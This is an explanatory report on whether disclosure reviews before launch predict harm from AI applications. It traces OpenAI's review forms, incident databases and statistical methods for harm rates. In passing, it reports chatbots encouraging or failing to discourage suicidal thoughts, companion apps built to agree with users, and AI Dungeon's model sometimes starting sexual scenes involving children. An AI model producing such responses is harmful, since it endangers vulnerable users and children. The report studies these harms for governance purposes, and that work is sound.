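# What information about an AI application predicts whether it will cause harm

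## What disclosure review is, and how OpenAI built, shortened and dropped one

A disclosure review is a check, before or around launch, of what a developer states about an AI application. The developer describes the product's purpose, users and design, and who looks at its output. Someone else, perhaps the company that supplies the model, a regulator, or a committee inside the developer's own firm, reads the description and decides whether the product may launch and on what conditions. An application is a product or service built on an AI system for a particular use, such as a tutoring chatbot or a tool that summarises contracts. It is distinct from the underlying model, which may support thousands of applications. The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use.

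A review like this is worth doing only if the answers help predict which applications will cause harm. Many questions that seem reasonable may not separate those applications from the presumably much larger number that never do. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a compulsory review of this kind for about two years, shortened it, and then dropped it. OpenAI left an unusually full public record of its questions, forms and reasons.

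### Five questions before launch

In June 2020 OpenAI opened access to GPT-3, a language model, through an API, which lets a developer's software send the model text and get a continuation back. OpenAI (2020) gave the risk of misuse as one reason for this arrangement. A company cannot take back a model it has published, but if it runs the model on its own servers, it can limit access to approved customers and uses, and can cut a customer off.

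OpenAI required a "production review" before an application could go live. It considered whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The question about risk seems out of place, because its answer looks more like a conclusion to be drawn from the other four than a fact about the application.

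Open-endedness, meaning how freely users can choose what the application produces, carried particular weight. OpenAI regarded products that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts as "especially susceptible to misuse". It also listed constraints that could make such products safer:

- a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves or carries out each output before it takes effect
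- restrictions on who may use the product
- content filters, and other processing of the text after the model has produced it
- caps on the length of input and output
- limits on topic
- active monitoring

OpenAI based all of this on judgement. It gave no figures on which kinds of application had gone wrong, and in 2020 there can't have been many such cases.

### The Pre-Launch Review Request

The review applied early in a product's life. According to Packt's *Going live*, a chapter in a handbook for GPT-3 developers, OpenAI treated an application as live once it served output to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who passed that limit without approval risked losing access immediately, and possibly permanently.

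OpenAI called its form the Pre-Launch Review Request and promised a reply, typically within two business days, in the shape of an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. Applicants first confirmed that they had read the company's use-case guidelines. They then supplied:

- contact details, a LinkedIn profile, and a company and website if they had them
- a description of no more than five lines, the application's primary use, and the API features it relied on
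- a video, at most two minutes per feature, of the application running on several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate
- the maximum number of characters an end user could enter and the maximum length of the output, with a few illustrative examples, above all where the developer wanted more than the default
- the kind of customers they expected, such as large businesses, academics or entrepreneurs, and the terms of any free trial
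- their safeguards, for which OpenAI suggested rate limits, content filters, humans in the loop, monitoring, the handling of personal data, and notices telling readers that an AI wrote the text

The handbook's section on the form, Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, adds that OpenAI also asked about growth plans.

Everything on the form except the video was the developer's description of the product. Only the video let a reviewer watch the product respond to something it should refuse or deflect, and the developer chose both the bad input and which recording to send.

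In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as jkane asked what reviewers were looking for. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the review was mainly about safety, not how original or compelling the idea was. The employee added that the questionnaire itself contained no requirements, and that applicants should answer as best they could, with a high-level summary of the system being enough. The employee also said that when OpenAI refused a product, it tried to explain what to change so that the product could pass.

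The requirements were in the use-case guidelines. They could be very specific, but whether an application met a numerical limit could depend heavily on what the developer decided to count. A developer in the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline* quoted the rule that OpenAI sometimes approved summarising tools if they accepted no more than a paragraph, or 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and ran its content filter on the result. The developer asked whether the cap covered everything a user typed or only each call to the model, and took from a reply that splitting a 600-token text into four calls might be acceptable. A contributor to jkane's thread had noticed that it was similarly unclear whether a document that users uploaded and then queried counted as user input.

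OpenAI treated chatbots more strictly. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another thread on the forum, a developer complained that the rules had changed halfway through development and now excluded their product. The reply quoted OpenAI's documentation on the risks behind the rules, which included false medical information, discrimination, personal distress, incitement to violence and, where software controlled machinery, physical injury. In response to those risks, OpenAI required chatbots to have a clear business purpose or clear value to users. The developer objected that this ignored context, because false information from a game character doesn't mislead anyone about the real world.

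One case in which OpenAI applied the principle became public in 2021. Jason Rohrer had built Project December, a service that let people create their own chatbots, and one man used it to simulate his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down. OpenAI based this ultimatum on how the design could be misused.

OpenAI's review operation was small by later standards. *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported just over 300 applications using the model in March 2021, although tens of thousands of developers were already building on the platform. That November, OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for access but kept the review before launch. Any developer in a supported country could then start experimenting immediately, and might eventually submit a form for review.

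### Misuse in unexpected forms

The Utah startup Latitude ran AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and an AI model writes what happens next. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its marketing. In the spring of 2021, OpenAI's new monitoring system detected players whose prompts led the game to write sexual scenes involving children.

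Before OpenAI went ahead with Latitude, it could have found out much of what a reviewer would have wanted to know. The game let players ask for almost anything. OpenAI required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its content filters. In the months after the game first launched in December 2019, on an earlier model, players had posted publicly that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Wired does not report whether Latitude ever filled in the review form, so the episode does not test the five questions.

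The AI Dungeon affair is also hard to classify as either misuse or malfunction. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with a working system, while malfunction is unintended harm that results from a system's error or failure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents (recorded events in which an AI system led, or nearly led, to harm), lists the affair under a title about players who "manipulated" the game, yet codes its intent as unintentional. In *Moral hazard*, a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, OpenAI's former head of product safety wrote that users sometimes started the sexual scenes and the AI sometimes did. If players had started 70 of 100 such scenes and the model the other 30, a single incident would contain 70 cases of misuse and 30 of malfunction. A question about the developer's plans against misuse would be relevant to the 70 but might have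 little to do with the 30.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reports that misuse differed considerably from what the company had expected. OpenAI had initially based its guidelines and detection systems on the risks that research had suggested, chiefly misleading political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, malware. It had since stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these, and had not expected others to be so common. Its examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI acknowledged that it had been slower to act where it had no clear policy. A pilot study also found that limits on output length, one of the items on the review form, had little effect on rule-breaking.

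This testimony is useful and against OpenAI's own interest, but the number is hard to interpret. OpenAI does not separate the actors it caught at review from those it caught by watching traffic. It also does not say how many people or applications the hundreds came from, or how many of them were developers and how many were end users of somebody else's product. The account does show that OpenAI, despite its research record on misuse, concentrated on the wrong threats when it wrote its questions in advance. OpenAI added that it was "actively exploring" ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

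### From a form to no form

By then the review was already getting lighter. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company reorganised its guidelines into "App Review" on 9 March 2022, and on 7 June it sorted applications into categories with requirements for each. In a notice at the top of the old Pre-Launch Review Request, OpenAI told developers to use a simplified form instead.

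On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers who complied with its policies launch as soon as they had submitted the form, without waiting. The App Registration form is consistent with that rule. In it, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes covering what the application did, which API features it used, who its target users were, and any safety measures the developer wished to mention. The developer then confirmed that the product followed the use-case policy and that it sent end-user IDs, the labels that allow a provider to tell one end user's requests from another's. A final box was for developers who could not comply. OpenAI no longer asked separate questions about input and output length, or told developers to show the product handling an inappropriate input. The end-user IDs are a sign that the company's attention was moving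 towards tracing abuse after launch, since they help a great deal with that but not with judging a proposal.

This arrangement lasted fifteen days, until OpenAI ended registration on 9 November 2022 and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods".

Developers had mixed feelings about the change. One contributor to the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process* recalled long delays under the old system and described the new one as self-assessment at the developer's own risk. Another worried about spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misunderstood the rules. In *Sent In The Form For Application Approval Months Ago With No Response*, a developer who had waited close to two months learned from another user that the review no longer existed.

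The following spring, in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI listed the removal of the pre-launch review among changes it had made over the previous six months in response to customers, and said better automated monitoring had made the removal possible. In TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data to train its models*, a spokesperson said developers had previously queued for approval of an "app idea in concept", and "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved". OpenAI would now monitor traffic and investigate applications that looked bad, the spokesperson said. TechCrunch noted that automation also eased the load on OpenAI's review staff and let the company take on more developers when it was under growing pressure to turn a profit.

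The approval figure is the closest thing to a result that OpenAI ever released about its review, but it shows very little about whether the review worked. Nearly every application would pass a perfect review if nearly every developer had a harmless product, but nearly every application would also pass a review that could not tell harmful products from harmless ones. Some developers whose products would have failed may also have read the guidelines and either trimmed the design or given up before applying. The spokesperson's phrase about ideas "in concept" seems more informative, because it is an admission that reviewers were judging plans, while monitoring (watching use after launch for signs of harm or rule-breaking) covers what people do with the product. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which AI companies describe their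 safety practices, OpenAI lists classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis as its means of detecting misuse.

### What OpenAI still reviews in 2026

Under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI still requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for "model-access intermediaries", meaning platforms that let third parties reach OpenAI's models directly. Using a model to power an application's own features does not by itself require approval. OpenAI may also grant particular partners exceptions to some of its other restrictions. It says it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards, and the partner's commitments on compliance. Each approval covers only the partner, use and conditions for which it was granted.

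Part of this predates the November 2026 update. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the October 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence uses. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the national security rules as existing principles now written into the policy, and lists the approval requirement for intermediaries as a separate change.

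OpenAI's 2026 factors give more weight to the partner's identity and promises than its five questions from 2020 did. Both lists include the proposed use and the safeguards, but the 2026 list no longer names open-endedness or end users. Open-endedness arguably still matters, because a platform that gives other people direct access to a model is about as open-ended as a product can be, and it is one of the few kinds of product whose developers must still ask OpenAI first. Other developers no longer have to fill in a form, but they must still follow the rules. For instance, they may not automate high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment or medicine without human review, and they are responsible for noticing that this rule applies to them.

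OpenAI makes a further exception for products it distributes itself. In 2025 it began reviewing third-party apps before publishing them in a directory inside ChatGPT (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Its current *Plugin guidelines* require a verified developer, a published privacy policy and, where users must log in, a working demo account with sample data. Developers must also label each tool by whether it only reads information, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet. These questions are narrower than those of 2020 and much easier to check, because the reviewer can try the product. OpenAI no longer asks developers to justify their labels. An automated review looks for mistakes, and developers can appeal.

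### The missing figures, and the terms for them

OpenAI has not published rates of harm for the applications it reviewed or for those that later launched without review. Nor has it published applicants' answers alongside what happened to their products. The case therefore shows what a well-resourced provider thought worth asking and how its views changed, but not whether the review prevented any harm or which of the five questions were useful. Simply comparing the years before and after November 2022 would not have answered these questions either, because OpenAI says its monitoring improved over the same period.

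An invented example shows which figures would be needed. Suppose a provider has 10,000 applications, classes each one at launch as open-ended or constrained, and counts a year later how many have caused harm.

| | Caused harm | Caused no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Constrained | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
| All applications | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all applications that cause harm in a given period, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. At that rate, a reviewer who approved every form unread would be right 99% of the time, which is another reason not to rely on a high approval rate.

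A *predictor* is a fact known before the outcome that separates applications with higher and lower rates of harm. Open-endedness is a predictor here because 3% of the open-ended applications caused harm, compared with 0.5% of the constrained ones. The *rate ratio* is the first percentage divided by the second, which is 6. An *odds ratio* compares the odds of harm, meaning the number of harmful applications for each harmless one. The odds were 60 to 1,940 for open-ended applications and 40 to 7,960 for constrained ones, which gives an odds ratio of about 6.2. The two ratios are close when harm is rare but differ more when it is common. If 60% of one group and 20% of another caused harm, the rate ratio would be 3 and the odds ratio 6, so a reader who mistook the odds ratio for the rate ratio would think the predictor twice as strong as it is.

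Whether a question with a rate ratio of 6 is worth putting on a form also depends on its sensitivity and precision. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful applications that a question or review flags. A reviewer who flagged every open-ended application would catch 60 of the 100 harmful ones, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged applications that turn out to be harmful, which here is 60 of 2,000, or 3%. The reviewer would delay 1,940 harmless products to catch 60 harmful ones, and would approve the other 40 harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harm is and how damaging the delay is.

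Another factor is *exposure*, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, which can be measured in users, conversations, decisions or miles. Suppose the open-ended applications average 6,000 users each and the constrained ones 1,000. The first group then has 12 million users and 60 harmful applications, and the second has 8 million users and 40 harmful applications. Both groups have 5 harmful applications per million users, so the sixfold difference disappears after adjusting for exposure. Open-endedness would still identify the applications more likely to cause harm, but only because they had more users, and a question about expected users would identify them equally well.

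A predictor of harm doesn't have to be a cause of it. Suppose 3% of developers who leave the safeguards box empty go on to cause harm, against 1% of those who fill it in. A reviewer can use the empty box to decide where to look first, even without knowing why the two go together. But if the provider makes the box compulsory, and careless developers type in a sentence without changing their products, the harm will stay the same and the reviewer will lose the signal.

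## What incident records can and cannot show about risk

Because providers' own figures are missing, most of what outsiders know about AI harm comes from public collections of incidents, which are drawn mainly from news stories. These collections are good evidence that a kind of harm has happened at least once. They are much weaker evidence of whether it happens more often with one kind of application than with another, which a reviewer needs to know.

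### How the three main records come together

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom happen to read an article about an incident and send it in. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Editors merge reports of the same event, which had left 1,460 incidents at the time of the count.

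The AI Incident Database's editorial rules limit what people can learn from it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) asks editors to identify a specific event, an AI system, a harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. Editors must also judge that the harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the system. They normally leave out failures that stay inside testing, security holes that nobody has exploited, and ordinary downtime. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a case qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. This rule is sensible for a record of harm, but it leaves the database with hardly any trace of built-in safeguards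 that worked, and safeguards are one of the main subjects of a disclosure review.

The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also relies on the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes both collections as voluntary and crowdsourced, with staff filtering submissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIAAIC's definition of an incident includes events that only potentially cause harm.

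The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, collects incident records automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could), and unrelated news. The OECD says in one place that this produces around 10 incidents or hazards a day, and in another that it produces around 30. The system adds new articles to an event for only four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate event. News of a lawsuit filed a year after an injury could therefore add a second incident to the OECD's list, whereas the AI Incident Database's editors would file it as another report on the first.

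When Mengesha and colleagues compared the OECD monitor with the AI Incident Database, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had more than six times as many incidents as the database, although both probably draw on many of the same news sources. By early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards combined.

### Why a count is not a rate

TIME reported that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the total for 2024. This rise alone doesn't show that AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI and how likely a harm is to be recorded, as well as on how often a given amount of use leads to harm.

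The number of incidents in a database can rise even as a product becomes less risky to use. Suppose people use a product 10 million times in one year, it causes 10 harms per million uses, and journalists report a tenth of those harms. The database gains 10 incidents. The next year, people use the product 20 million times, the developer has halved the rate to 5 harms per million uses, and journalists, now interested, report three in ten. The product still causes 100 harms, but the database gains 30 incidents.

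Dividing the number of reported incidents by the volume of AI news removes some of the effect of media interest. The OECD has done this and found that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to get more attention. But news volume is a poor measure of how much AI is used. A theme's share of coverage also depends on how much coverage other themes get. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks the shares of 14 themes, so a wave of stories about deepfakes would lower the share of every other theme, including any whose harms were growing.

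The same three factors distort comparisons between applications. The ratio of recorded incidents for two kinds of application equals the ratio of their true incident rates, multiplied by the ratio of their exposure and by the ratio of the chances that their incidents are reported. The ratio of true rates therefore can't be worked out from recorded incidents alone.

Some kinds of harm are probably far more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Small differences at each filter compound. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each of the six filters and another has a 50% chance, 26% of the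 first kind will reach the database but only 1.6% of the second, so the first would appear about 17 times as often even if the two were equally common.

Incidents that get recorded are likely to be sudden, dramatic, obviously connected to AI and reported in English. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral. They contrast this with a hypothetical credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations or in routine administration. They warn researchers not to present its counts as comparative safety rates without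 a defensible measure of exposure. The database's own guidance to users is likewise to treat it as representative of "public incidents" only.

Good reporting is possible where an industry has built systems for it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. According to a figure that Mengesha and colleagues cite, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. AI harms vary so much that the reporting rate may be near 91% for some and below 4.8% for many. New laws will be of limited help. Under the EU's AI Act, reports of serious incidents go to authorities that have no mandate to combine or publish them, and California's law covers only a few large developers and very severe events.

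Another problem is deciding what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database counts the scandal, which harmed many families, as one incident, the same as a collision that dents one car. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem.

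### Separating more use from more danger

Mengesha and colleagues have made the most careful attempt so far to get around these difficulties with public data. Their method compares two periods, usually consecutive years, and estimates harm and exposure separately for each.

The analyst begins with a question that specifies the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For example, the analyst might ask how many people over 70 who receive a call from a cloned voice lose money in a year. To write such a question, the analyst has to decide what belongs in the denominator, whereas a question like "are voice scams getting worse?" doesn't specify one.

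Next, the analyst estimates the total harm and the total exposure in each period, using the best of four tiers of evidence that is available:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that companies must file
2. a figure built from several partial sources, with incident databases supplying a minimum for the harm
3. a plausible range from experts
4. abstention, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree

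Abstaining is a result in its own right, because it tells a regulator that nobody currently has the data to answer the question.

The analyst then compares the two trends. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure has risen. This gives four classes, depending on whether exposure rose or fell and whether harm per unit of exposure rose or fell.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
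|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

"Mitigating" is a slightly misleading name. Mengesha and colleagues take it to suggest that existing safeguards are working, but the rate can also fall because the newest users are at lower risk than the earliest ones. Total harm may still be growing while the rate falls.

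Finally, the analyst attaches an uncertainty factor to each of the four estimates. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half the estimate and double it. A simulation repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and classifies each draw. Draws in which either trend is nearly flat count as unclassifiable. The calculation then moves more weight to "unclassifiable" if a trend rises in some draws and falls in others.

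### The chatbot and self-harm case

The paper's main worked example concerns American users who turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the periods are 2024 and 2025.

Incident databases were of little use for measuring this. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. It estimated two cases of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that described general patterns, one based on a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues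 treat these figures as consistent with a rise in harm, but their script is supposed to return no conclusion if either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024.

The main estimates rest on OpenAI's data instead. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from these results that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, and they applied OpenAI's percentages to all of these users.

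| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm rose, but exposure rose faster, so the class is Mitigating. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method gives 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. The 58.6% includes a penalty for draws that disagree, so it is not quite the probability that the chatbots improved. Without the penalty, the same inputs would give roughly 82% to Mitigating.

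The bottom row is the weak point. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure just gives back that share, averaged over the year. If the user numbers are wrong, the error largely cancels out. But if other companies' chatbots improved less than OpenAI's, or if responses to OpenAI's difficult test conversations aren't typical, the result would change. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this, noting that OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and that most of the high-profile suicides involved teenagers, many of whom use companion apps designed to agree with them. The average for all chatbots could fall while the rate on those apps rose. The 4 million are also bad responses, and nobody knows how many of them led to an injury.

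Even so, the case shows how misleading a raw count can be. The databases held a handful of individual cases to represent millions of conversations, and only a provider could supply the total number of conversations needed to calculate a rate.

The method works better with self-driving cars, because US companies must report certain crashes. Reports of crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the method gave "Mitigating" 91% of the weight.

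Researchers can't estimate a rate of harm from incident records for several questions that matter for misuse. Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate for AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms or for investment scams that use deepfakes. Attackers hide their activity and most failed attempts go unreported, so researchers can't count the opportunities for harm. They also gave no estimate for wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. Only a few cases were documented each year, and the best available figures on searches covered federal agencies, although state and local police run most searches.

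### Applications that never enter the comparison

Even a complete record of incidents would leave out the applications that caused no harm. In the invented example of 10,000 applications introduced earlier, 100 caused harm, 60 of them open-ended and 40 constrained. A perfect incident database would contain only those 100. The 60–40 split is of little use without knowing how many applications of each kind exist. Open-ended applications made up 2,000 of the 10,000, so their rate of harm was six times that of constrained ones. If they had made up 8,000, the same 100 incidents would have meant that they caused harm at less than half the rate of constrained ones. The same problem applies to the share of incidents in each *risk tier*. A risk tier is a category of applications, usually defined by field of use, that carries a set level of obligations. Medical devices are a partial exception, because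 regulators list the devices they authorise as well as those that companies recall.

A provider that compares all the applications it reviewed can see outcomes only for those the reviewer let through, which researchers call the *selective labels problem*. A judge deciding on bail creates the same gap, because nobody finds out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled. A reviewer also changes the applications that do launch, by insisting on a filter or a narrower purpose.

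Suppose a provider receives 1,000 open-ended applications. Reviewers refuse the 300 that look worst, of which 10% would have caused harm. They require safeguards for another 400, which cuts the rate of harm in that group from 4% to 1%. They approve the remaining 300 without changes, and 1% of those cause harm. Of the 700 that launch, 7 cause harm, which is 1%. If constrained applications also cause harm at a rate of 1%, an analyst will find that open-endedness does not predict harm and may recommend that reviewers stop asking about it. Without review, however, 49 of the 1,000 would have caused harm, and the question looks useless only because reviewers used it to prevent most of that harm.

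A question may also seem useless because it is useless, and data from launched applications alone can't show which explanation is right. To find out, a provider could approve a random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, which may be acceptable if the worst likely outcome is spam but not if it is a death. It could also compare reviewers who differ in strictness, if it assigns applications to them at random. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using staggered changes in regulation and legal thresholds, such as a transaction value above which a rule requires human review. Applications just above and just below the threshold should be similar in most other ways.

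### Coders who disagree

To test a predictor, somebody has to decide which applications have the feature and which outcomes count as harm. Two careful people can read the same reports and decide differently.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. MIT measured their agreement with a weighted kappa, a statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, which by a common convention are "fair" and "moderate" agreement.

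The pilot covered only ten incidents. The severity figure draws on 100 ratings, because the reviewers scored each incident for ten types of harm, but the figure for EU risk level draws on only ten ratings. MIT notes that with a sample of ten, changing one classification moves simple percentage agreement by ten points and can move kappa by more. The pilot is therefore better evidence that disagreement is a problem than of how large the problem is. Paeth and colleagues similarly found, from years of experience, that clearer definitions and examples reduce the variation between coders but don't remove it.

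Language models can classify incidents more cheaply, and MIT's tracker already uses one. In the same pilot, four of eight models agreed with the reviewers' consensus on EU risk level less than would be expected by chance. After MIT clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement matched or exceeded that between the two reviewers on every measure. But MIT had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used for this test, and the reviewers' own agreement on severity was only 0.31.

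Coding errors usually make a predictor look weaker than it is. If coders put a random 20% of the 10,000 invented applications in the wrong group, the rate ratio for open-endedness would fall from 6 to about 2.7. The direction of the error is less predictable when coders already know the outcome. Someone who has just read about a disaster may be more likely to describe the product as badly supervised, which would exaggerate the association. Incident databases are prone to this bias because their coders work from reports written after the harm.

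Incident records may also lack the relevant features. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists the level of autonomy and the nature of the end user among the fields in the AI Incident Database, but many incidents have not been coded in this detail. Paeth and colleagues report that in 2024 the two most prominent classification schemes covered 214 and 188 of more than 750 incidents.

### What a sound test would need

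A sound test would start from a list of deployments, including those that never caused harm. Someone would have recorded the features of interest for each one before launch, so that the outcome could not influence the description. The researchers would define harm in advance, narrowly enough that two coders would usually agree on it. They would follow each application for a known period, because older applications have had more time to cause harm, and they would measure exposure and adjust for it.

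It would also have to be large. Srivastava and Sah propose more than 500 incidents from several fields, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, to have a good chance of detecting a threefold difference between high and low automation. They also want experts to agree on the level of automation with a kappa above 0.75. If 1% of applications cause harm each year, finding 500 harmful ones would require following a list of about 50,000 for a year. Large providers and app stores may have lists that long, but few others will.

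Researchers could use a case-control design to avoid studying every application in detail. They would take all the harmful applications and a random sample of the harmless ones. From the 10,000 invented applications, they could take the 100 that caused harm, 60 of them open-ended, and 400 of the 9,900 that didn't, of which about 78 would be open-ended. The odds ratio would be 60/40 divided by 78/322, or about 6.2, the same as for the full list, and they would have read 500 files instead of 10,000. The harmless sample must come from the same list of deployments as the harmful cases, so an incident database can't supply it.

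If the test found a difference, a hidden common cause might still be responsible. Careless developers, for instance, might prefer open-ended designs and also neglect everything else. Srivastava and Sah recommend checking this with the *E-value*, a measure that Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. For a rate ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

With a rate ratio of 2, the E-value is about 3.4. Carelessness could account for the whole difference if it were about 3.4 times as common among developers of open-ended applications and also multiplied the rate of harm by about 3.4. If either figure were lower, the other would have to be higher. The E-value is about 11.5 for a rate ratio of 6, but only 1.7 for a rate ratio of 1.2, which a fairly modest common cause could fully explain.

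The number of users explained all of the sixfold difference in the earlier example, even though the E-value for that difference is 11.5. If nearly all open-ended applications have a large user base and hardly any constrained ones do, the link between size and design is far stronger than 11.5, and size then has to multiply the rate of harm by only a little over 6 to explain the difference. Researchers should therefore adjust for exposure first and calculate the E-value on whatever difference remains. The E-value also does not account for miscoding, uneven press coverage or chance, which need separate checks.

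A low E-value matters most to a reviewer who requires developers to narrow their products before launch, because that requirement assumes that the design itself affects the risk of harm.

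## Whether the field of use predicts harm

Reviewers often sort applications first by field, such as medicine, credit, hiring or policing, because the same mistake does more harm in some fields than in others. Suppose a tool for sorting documents misfiles 1 in 100. If a marketing department uses it on customer feedback, the resulting chart will be slightly inaccurate. But an employer that uses it on job applications may turn away 1 applicant in 100 by mistake, and those applicants will probably never find out.

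This argument is about how severe a harm is when it happens. It doesn't show that applications in medicine or hiring cause harm more often than others, which would need separate evidence.

### How the EU sorts by field

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns this reasoning into law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) summarises its four risk tiers:

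- *prohibited* systems, such as those that manipulate people through subliminal techniques or run social scoring for a government
- *high-risk* systems, which companies may sell if they meet strict requirements
- systems with *transparency obligations*, such as chatbots, which must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI
- *low-risk* systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated

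The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale, as some medical devices do. The second is to have a use listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, also lists biometrics, migration and access to essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that judging whether a person is creditworthy is also high-risk.

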